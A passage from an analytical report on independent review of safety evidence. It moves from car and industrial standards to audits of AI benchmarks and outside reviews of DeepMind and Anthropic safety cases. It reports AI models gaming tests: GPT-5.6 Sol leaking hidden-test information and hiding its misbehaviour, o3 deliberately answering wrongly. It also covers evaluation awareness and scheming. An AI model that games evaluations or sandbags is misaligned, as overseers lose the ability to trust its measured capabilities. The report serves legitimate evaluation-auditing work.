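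Re-analysis may also be worthwhile even if it rarely overturns a conclusion. Companies that know the FDA will examine their data have a strong reason to get the analysis right before they submit it, and many drugs approved in Europe also go to the FDA. Counting only the errors found in submitted work misses this effect.

### Independence in car and industrial standards

Car manufacturers and their suppliers do much of the checking themselves. The ISO 26262 standard covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction, such as an airbag that fires without a crash. It separates three checks. In a confirmation review, a reviewer judges whether a key document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, gives convincing evidence of its contribution to safety. In a functional safety audit, an auditor checks whether the team followed the required process. In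 a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the product itself achieves functional safety.

An organisation that does only the audit is open to Power's objection. ISO 26262 limits this problem by also requiring the assessment for the more serious hazards. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) scale, according to how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a similar scale from 1 to 4, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL). The table gives the minimum independence each standard requires of whoever does the functional safety assessment.

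| Standard and level | Who must carry out the assessment |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL A | No requirement |
| ISO 26262, ASIL B | Assessment recommended; if done, by someone other than the author of the work |
| ISO 26262, ASIL C | Someone outside the team, who reports to a different direct superior |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority to release the product |
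| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | An independent person |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

The automotive standard ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 can both allow a company's own staff to do the assessment, even at their highest levels, if the assessors' management and resources are separate from the project's. This is cheaper than hiring an outside firm, and it lets people who know the product in detail assess it. But they still work for a company that wants to sell it. Boeing's delegated engineers were in a similar position when some of them reported undue pressure.

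As an exception to its sliding scale, ISO 26262 requires reviewers of the hazard analysis to have the highest level of independence, whatever grade the hazards receive. The grade determines how much checking follows, so without this rule, a team that underrated a hazard could avoid the review that would expose the mistake.

### Whether these regimes prevent accidents

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, and better evidence is hard to get partly because disasters are rare. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil installations in 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. If such a disaster would have happened once every 20 years on average under the old rules, the chance of 30 years without one would still be about 22%, even if the new rules had achieved nothing. Operators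 also changed their equipment and working practices in response to the fire, so a longer record without disasters would not show which change was responsible.

For the same reason, a regulator can learn more from smaller, more frequent events. The British authorities have collected reports of offshore oil and gas leaks since 1992, and a fall in serious leaks would be better evidence than the absence of another Piper Alpha. It would still be imperfect, because how carefully companies report leaks changes over time. The safety record for cars is hard to use for other reasons. Drivers, roads and crash protection affect deaths far more than electronic faults do. Most large manufacturers also adopted ISO 26262 after its first edition in 2011, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with.

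The best causal evidence on safety checks comes from ordinary workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) examines a California programme that inspected randomly chosen workplaces. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar ones it had not chosen, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Random selection makes it much less likely that the inspected companies were improving anyway. But the inspectors visited workplaces, looked for familiar hazards and could impose penalties. The study supports inspection of that kind, and gives little reason to think that reading a safety case would reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe in the same way.

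The case for nuclear and medical review therefore rests mostly on what reviewers find and on reasonable expectations about what would happen without them. Even the airline industry's good record has too many other causes to show whether review works.

### What carries over to AI

The acceptance review is the easiest feature to copy. If an evaluation report omits the model version, the number of runs or the test settings, a regulator could return it before an expert reviews it. The regulator would need to label the result as the FDA does, so that nobody could present an accepted report as an approved one.

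Deep sampling should also work well, because AI evaluations leave detailed records. In the invented report, a reviewer who picked four of the 100 transcripts at random would have had a 91% chance of opening at least one of the 45 in which the tool broke. The reviewer could then search all 100 for the same error message, much as ONR's inspectors take further samples to look for a particular weakness. If only five runs had broken, the reviewer would have had just a 19% chance of finding one, but the score would have been much closer to the truth. The reviewer must choose the transcripts, and the developer must supply all of them, including those from abandoned runs.

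The exception in ISO 26262 is worth adopting for capability thresholds. A developer's evaluation often determines whether a model gets close outside review, so a faulty test can prevent that review, as it could have in the invented report. An independent reviewer should therefore check the test that assigns a model to the low-risk group, even if everything after that gets a lighter review.

IEC 61508 requires more independent assessment when a design is new or complex, and frontier models are usually both. Applied strictly, this rule would have an independent organisation assess most serious AI hazards. It is difficult to find enough people who have the skills and don't already work for a developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality, and consider their two highest levels of assurance not yet feasible.

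Some parts of these regimes depend on knowledge that AI developers and regulators don't yet have. ONR's inspectors judge a safety case against good practice that earlier assessments have found adequate, while an AI reviewer may have to decide what good practice is during the review. NRC engineers have equations and experiments that let them calculate a reactor's behaviour from its design, but nobody can yet do the same to find out whether an AI model will help someone make a weapon. ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions, whereas a language model can cause harm while its software works exactly as written. A separate car industry standard, ISO 21448, is probably the closer model for AI because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in unusual light.

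AI reviewers have an advantage over nuclear reviewers because they can copy a model and run it thousands of times before release, in situations that would be too dangerous to create at a power plant. This makes it more practical to repeat tests and add new ones, though a test that misses the relevant danger will miss it on every run. Conclusions about AI systems also go out of date quickly, since a developer can change a model or its tools in a day. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding should include the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stops being true. A clerk could check some of those assumptions, such as the model version and the list of permitted tools, and call the experts back when they change.

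## Errors found when AI evaluations were re-examined

Developers and outside testers often measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a program. Between February and July 2026, auditors reported faults in a large share of the tasks in three well-known benchmarks, and METR published a result for one model that varied more than twentyfold depending on how some runs were scored. These benchmarks test coding and mathematics, not weapon-making, but OpenAI also uses coding scores to track risks under its Preparedness Framework. The cases are prominent because something was wrong, so they illustrate kinds of fault but can't be used to estimate how common faults are.

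### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its own fix passes a set of hidden tests. Many of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

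In 49 of these problems, the tests required a detail that the bug report never mentioned. For example, one set of tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the bug but gave the function another name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for extra features. One of these problems came from a code change that had fixed three bugs, but the model saw a description of only one. The remaining seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

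The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 audited problems, which were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362. If no model could fairly pass those 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, only slightly above what models had already reached.

The auditors also found signs of contamination, a fault that raises scores. A model is contaminated if it was trained on the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2, a newer model, had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned `edit_only`, a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the bug report did not explicitly specify it.

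To test for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns and could change its approach according to the answers. A second model graded how much each of the three recalled, and another check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions. All three models could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems.

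The 80.9% score by itself does not show whether the unfair tests made it too low or memorised answers made it too high. The 31 near-impossible tasks alone account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month improvement.

Technical review had also failed in 2024, when the engineers looked for this kind of unfair test but still let the 82 problems through. The later team probably did better partly because it had a list of problems that a strong model kept failing, so it knew where to look.

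### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company reported a similar audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter compared each task's instructions with its tests and with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could inspect the project's code and run the tests then investigated each flagged task several times. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

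The two counts are not fully independent, because both groups examined only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither could find faults it had missed in the other 445. The groups also disagreed about what was wrong. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The audit makes the top score of 80.3% suspicious. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6% by the agents' count, or 65.9% by the engineers'. Adding every task whose main fault was weak tests raises those figures to only 76.7% and 75.3%. If either count is right, the leading model must have passed some tasks by guessing an unstated requirement or by already having the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis,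 a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories of code changes.

In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor reports auditing the whole benchmark and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The contributor raised this with the maintainers and got no reply.

### FrontierMath

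FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the scoring software compares this with a stored answer. If the stored answer is wrong, the software marks a correct answer as wrong.

Early human checks had suggested that about one in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. Epoch then corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

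Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected set, but their ranking stayed similar. The errors had therefore mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and had affected the models in much the same way. The similar ranking is of some use to a customer choosing the best model. It is less useful for a safety decision, because a capability threshold is an absolute score, and errors that lower every model's score can put a dangerous model below the threshold.

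It is unclear how much the errors lowered scores. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4, the hardest problems, before the correction and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. But Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. A model that had solved 18 of the original 50, and then solved those 18 again along with all 12 corrected problems, would score about 70%. The corrections could therefore account for nearly all the rise only if the model solved almost all the corrected problems and kept almost all its earlier successes. Different test settings or chance may have contributed.

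### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) published three time horizon estimates from the same runs.

| How METR scored the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
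|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

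Each scoring method has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could also have solved honestly, while counting it as success partly measures skill at fooling the scoring program. Leaving out the runs assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, as the 21.8% figure did in the invented report. They were not representative here, because METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

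METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its safety conclusion did not depend on its own measurement.

If METR had published only the first row, a clerical checker would have found a score, a method and an interval. An expert might have found the interval reassuring, although it covers chance variation and not the choice of scoring method. A reviewer can see how much that choice matters by reading the transcripts, but would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks to learn what the model can do without them. METR believes that how prompts and instructions are worded also affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might reduce cheating.

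### What other reviewers found in transcripts

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of transcripts from public benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from testing organisations. They found that some scores were too high because agents (AI systems that work through many steps using tools) had looked up the answers online or altered the scoring code. Other scores were too low, and a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

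Kirgis and colleagues also examined the τ-bench Airline benchmark, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. Their measure gives credit only for tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts. They found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused the benchmark to understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50%.

A model can also score low because it refuses to attempt tasks. The UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*). If a scoring program marks these refusals as failures, the model can appear unable to do tasks that it only declined to attempt. This is a serious mistake in a safety test, because an attacker may be able to persuade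 or retrain the model to comply.

Reviewers sometimes find such faults only after testing has finished. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested an agent supplied with the official τ-bench code, then had to discard the results because the agent's worked examples included real tasks from the benchmark.

Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, since a single task may produce hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Mohl and colleagues therefore built AI scanners that search for four faults: access to the answers, broken tools, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. The scanners found problems in five widely used benchmarks, and people then confirmed these problems. Some would have been very hard for a human reviewer to find unaided.

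The scanners also missed some faults, and how well they worked depended on the benchmark, the type of fault and the model doing the scanning. Their measured accuracy may be too high, because the people who graded the final test could see the scanners' output and may have been less likely to notice faults that the scanners had missed.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a reviewer needs to check to rule out a fault in 5% or more of a benchmark's runs. They assumed that people notice 80% of faults and scanners detect 50%. A person would have to read about 75 randomly chosen transcripts without finding a fault, and a scanner would have to check about 120.

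Reviewers also need the full transcripts. BenchGuard, an automated auditing tool that Mohl and colleagues describe, found 83.3% of the known faults in one scientific benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with them. In another benchmark, where only summaries of the transcripts were available, the benefit was inconsistent.

### Weak elicitation

Kirgis and colleagues consider transcripts necessary but do not claim they are sufficient. Transcripts record what a model did with the prompts, tools and time it had. They may contain signs that better elicitation would have raised the score, such as runs that stopped at a token limit, but can't show by how much.

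In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that when Epoch AI ran the test in April 2025, the score was closer to 10%. OpenAI had used a pre-release version of the model, and the set of problems had changed since then. Thinking time may also have mattered. A comment under the LessWrong post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. A more careful reading of Epoch's transcripts would not have raised its score to 25%.

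A reviewer has to rerun the test with a stronger setup to check for weak elicitation. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools often improves performance by more than 10%. They also cite research in which each tenfold increase in the token budget kept raising agents' performance on hacking tasks by about the same amount. In such cases, the score may not level off at any budget, so the reviewer should report scores at several budgets and compare those budgets with what a real attacker could afford.

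### Evaluation awareness

Transcripts are a better guide to evaluation awareness when the model writes down its reasoning. In one example from Kirgis and colleagues, o3 reasoned that its developers would penalise it for doing too well on physics questions, so it should get some wrong on purpose. Without the written reasoning, the answers would have looked like ignorance. But if a model recognises a test without mentioning it, its transcript may look the same as that of a model that hasn't recognised the test.

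METR saw substantial signs in GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning that the model knew about its situation and was thinking about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported several kinds of misbehaviour, including the model's attempts to conceal it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI had also avoided training the model on its written reasoning, so the model had less pressure to hide its intentions there.

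METR adds that it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved less, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR finds this plausible partly because of the awareness that GPT-5.6 Sol showed. It thinks testers cannot settle the question with ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Further tests could reduce the doubt. A reviewer could give the model pairs of tasks that need the same skill, where one looks like an exam and the other like ordinary work. A clear difference in the results would suggest that recognising the test affects the model's behaviour. If there is no difference, the model might have recognised both as tests, so the reviewer should also compare the results with records from real use. To check for deliberate underperformance, the reviewer could train the model briefly on similar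 tasks and see whether its score rises by more than so little training should produce.

### Who did the auditing

OpenAI audited two benchmarks on which its own models compete. Its finding that tests reject correct solutions makes those models look better than their scores suggest, although OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and withdrew its own recommendation. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a benchmark it had created. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. METR is an outside tester, but it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

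A developer has a commercial reason to find faults that lower its model's scores on coding and mathematics tests. It has less reason to look for broken tools or unfair tests in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a low score may let it release the model without extra safeguards. An outside reviewer of a safety evaluation should therefore look especially hard for faults that make the model seem less capable.

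### Which depth of review exposes each fault

The table sorts the faults by the shallowest level of review at which a competent reviewer could reliably find them. This sorting is our own judgement.

| Shallowest depth | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Presence | The report omits the sample size, test settings or margin of error | A report that gives only a percentage |
| 2. Consistency | The score belongs to a different model version or set of questions, and the documents say so | o3 on FrontierMath |
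| 3. Argument | The test does not measure the ability that the report claims | Treating code that passes its tests as code that is ready to use |
| 4. Underlying record | Tests reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones | SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro |
| 4. Underlying record | The stored answer or the problem is wrong | FrontierMath |
| 4. Underlying record | Tools fail, or the scoring program counts refusals as inability | The model that refused about 30% of its tasks |
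| 4. Underlying record | The agent copies the answer or exploits the scoring program | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 5. Repeated or new tests | The model memorised the answers in training | SWE-bench Verified |
| 5. Repeated or new tests | Weak elicitation hides what the model can do | Hacking tasks with a small token budget |
| 5. Repeated or new tests | The model behaves differently because it recognises the test | A model that never mentions the test in its reasoning |

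Some evaluations fail at the level of argument because they don't measure what they are meant to measure. Researchers call this a lack of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks and called for better standards for establishing construct validity. SWE-bench has this problem even when its tests work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would not accept half of the solutions that pass. An expert can question whether passing the tests means the software is good without seeing any code, but needs the solutions to measure how often it isn't.

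A clerical checker could find the first two faults in the table, but not most of the others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria in six categories. It was written because reports often leave out information that outsiders need to assess a test's quality. Developers can use it as a checklist, and others can use it to judge existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The developers published all three before the standard existed, so any gaps did not breach it.

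A trained clerk can use such a list to find a missing sample size, test setting or confidence interval. These details help the next reviewer. For example, Epoch AI publishes its limits for FrontierMath, including 1,000,000 tokens per problem and 30 seconds for each piece of code the model runs. An expert who knows these limits can ask whether they held the model back.

A developer could report all of this for SWE-bench Verified and still have used at least 82 faulty problems. A stricter checklist could also require the number of runs with tool failures, refusals or cheating, and the score under each reasonable way of counting them. The clerk would only confirm that the numbers were there, but an honest developer would have to examine the transcripts to produce them. A careless developer could enter zeros, so someone would still need to check a random sample of transcripts.

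## Outside reviews of frontier AI safety cases and risk reports

Transcripts can show whether a test worked, but a developer still has to argue from its test results to a conclusion about how dangerous its model is. From the summer of 2025 to May 2026, outside reviewers examined several such arguments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR did most of the reviews. Some reviewers had only a public paper, while others could question the developer's staff or test its unreleased models.

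### What reviewers found in a public paper

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The conclusion follows from two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

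*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but the team otherwise worked from public documents.

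Many of the reviewers' findings concern missing definitions. DeepMind never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also did not make clear whether the model included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. A clerk with a suitable checklist could have reported that these definitions were missing, but it takes an expert to see why they matter. For example, a model with tools may be able to do things that the tested model could not.

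DeepMind also did not explain what behaviour would show that the safety case no longer held, although the case depends on the model lacking some abilities that developers are working to improve.

The premise about stealth depends on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short analogy with human employees and no formal threat model or worked examples. A clerk checking for the examples would have noticed that they were missing.

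The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents that required no stealth. Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't count as a counterexample. The CrowdStrike outage does, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone, and it is enough to refute the claim as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could limit the claim to deliberate sabotage, but it would then need evidence for the narrower version.

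Barrett and colleagues also graded how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its claims. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on these particular tests of stealth and situational awareness, but only weak support for the claim the safety case needs, that Gemini would lack those abilities in real use. They gave the grades in words because they thought probabilities would be too subjective.

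The argument needs only one of the two inabilities, so weak support for both is less damaging than it sounds. If a reader is 70% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 70% sure that it lacks the awareness, and the two doubts are independent, the probability that it lacks at least one is 91%. But if the model deliberately underperformed, or would have done better with tools, both sets of results could be wrong for the same reason, and the probability could be little higher than 70%. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance.

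Some of the reviewers' criticism may be too harsh. They held the case to the standard of a document that supports a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it as exploratory research. They praised its explicit structure and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, to counter the authors' confirmation bias. That approach is good for finding faults, but a single review of one case, like the *BMJ* experiments, can't show how often the reviewers would object to a sound one. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and no second team reviewed the case by another method, so the project doesn't show how much the method contributed.

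The review examined only the argument. DeepMind had released its evaluations as open source, so another team could go further by rerunning them.

### What the developer's answers added

Anthropic has published reports on what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, released in October 2025, covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and concludes that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released it as practice for obligations it might later have under its policy on severe risks, according to the report.

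METR began reviewing a draft of Anthropic's risk report on August 20, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated October 28. According to the review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a draft review by an internal team, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked whether it could confirm each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. METR then interviewed one employee who had not seen the answers and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is a weak check on ten assumptions.

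METR made its most useful discovery by following up on an answer from Anthropic. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can lead a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A clerk checking only that the checklist was complete would have accepted the original answer. METR didn't open the training records itself, but Anthropic checked them because METR asked.

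An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic's revisions and answers had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out evaluation awareness as a problem for its tests.

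The review of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, was much faster. Anthropic sent a draft on February 11, 2026, METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic produced a revised report on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It raised two major objections. First, Anthropic relied on staged scenarios to test the model's intentions without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. Second, Anthropic offered little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR rated its agreement as "uncertain" for one of Anthropic's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment.

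Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers changed the review. METR dropped three objections entirely. In one of these cases, Anthropic had written that a test failed to bring out the model's full ability, without giving the score. METR asked about the score, and Anthropic confirmed that it was low.

In another answer, Anthropic told METR that the method of one experiment had problems, and that the model was probably less capable on that test than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability in question, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. That is a reasonable inference, and a reader of the public report couldn't have made it.

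METR reviewed the revised report separately in a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), where it removed two significant and six minor issues. It also moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing with Anthropic's claim that its training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR (2026) still recommended that readers use its review of the original version, much as Britain's nuclear regulator grades a safety case on the version it first receives.

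### A survey of 16 employees

METR's review of the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the clearest example of what a technical review can find. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field was very low. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and Anthropic treated that ability as an early warning for other fields.

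Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so those tests could no longer show that its abilities were limited. The company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its surrounding software and tools. Anthropic reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

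The original answers were less uniform. Eleven people chose the lowest option, three thought the model was likely to reach the threshold within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these last five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) records that one of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic had defined it. Anthropic believed this person was "clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no. The accurate count is 15 people who chose the lowest option, four of them only after a follow-up, and one who gave no direct answer.

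METR had itself made a related mistake in its February review of the sabotage report, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned about the missing answer only when it asked Anthropic about the survey in more detail for the later review.

The survey's lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", is a bigger problem than the miscount. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was a 0.1% chance. Even a unanimous result couldn't distinguish a true probability of 40% from one of 1%, because all 16 respondents would choose the lowest option in both cases if they judged the probability accurately. Surveying 160 people with the same options would not help. METR rated the sample size a minor issue and the options a significant one. It recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined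 as under 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Anthropic also followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. If people misread the question in both directions, this would correct only the mistakes that made the model look too capable. One of the 11, for example, might have pictured a much stricter threshold than Anthropic intended without anyone finding out. Asking all 16 what threshold they had in mind would have avoided the problem. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

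The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. It opened by telling them that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these issues minor. It was more concerned about whether staff could judge the matter at all, because its own randomised trials on AI and software developers had made it doubt that people are well calibrated about how AI affects their work.

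The argument around the survey also had gaps. A model might be dangerous without fully automating AI research. If it ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people still chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously. METR also wanted an explicit argument that automation would reach AI research before other dangerous fields, although it thought this was probably true.

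The table sorts these problems by what a reviewer would need to notice them. The sorting is our own.

| Problem | Where a reviewer could see it | Depth | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people first gave a higher answer | The risk report and Anthropic's published account of the model's tests, side by side | 2. Consistency | Little |
| Partial automation could also be dangerous | The risk report | 3. Argument | High |
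| Staff may judge AI's effects badly | The risk report, with research on similar surveys | 3. Argument | High |
| The risk report omits the word "modest" | The questionnaire | 4. Underlying record | Little |
| One person never directly answered | The record of the follow-up | 4. Underlying record | Little |
| The lowest option covers everything below 50% | The questionnaire | 4. Underlying record | Some |
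| The wording may encourage low answers | The questionnaire | 4. Underlying record | Some |

Even a leading expert would have needed more than the risk report to catch the miscount, which a junior reviewer could have found in the answer sheets. Access to the invoices mattered in the same way in the breast implant case. METR saw only part of the record, since it had the questionnaire but had to rely on Anthropic's account of the follow-up.

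METR started work on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, and finished two versions of the review on April 27. One covers the report as Anthropic issued it, and the other assumes that Anthropic would correct the count and add the missing word. METR published both in May.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, mainly its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic had also sent METR useful material that wasn't in the report, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

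Much of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. METR's agreement in May is therefore good reason to think the release turned out to be safe in this respect, but it couldn't have justified the decision in February.

Relying on months of uneventful use also resembles the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". The inference is stronger here, because many people were trying to use Opus 4.6 for research and would probably have noticed if it could replace researchers. It is weaker in the sabotage review, where METR also counted weeks of public use in the model's favour, because sabotage could be rare and hard to notice.

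### Advice before a release

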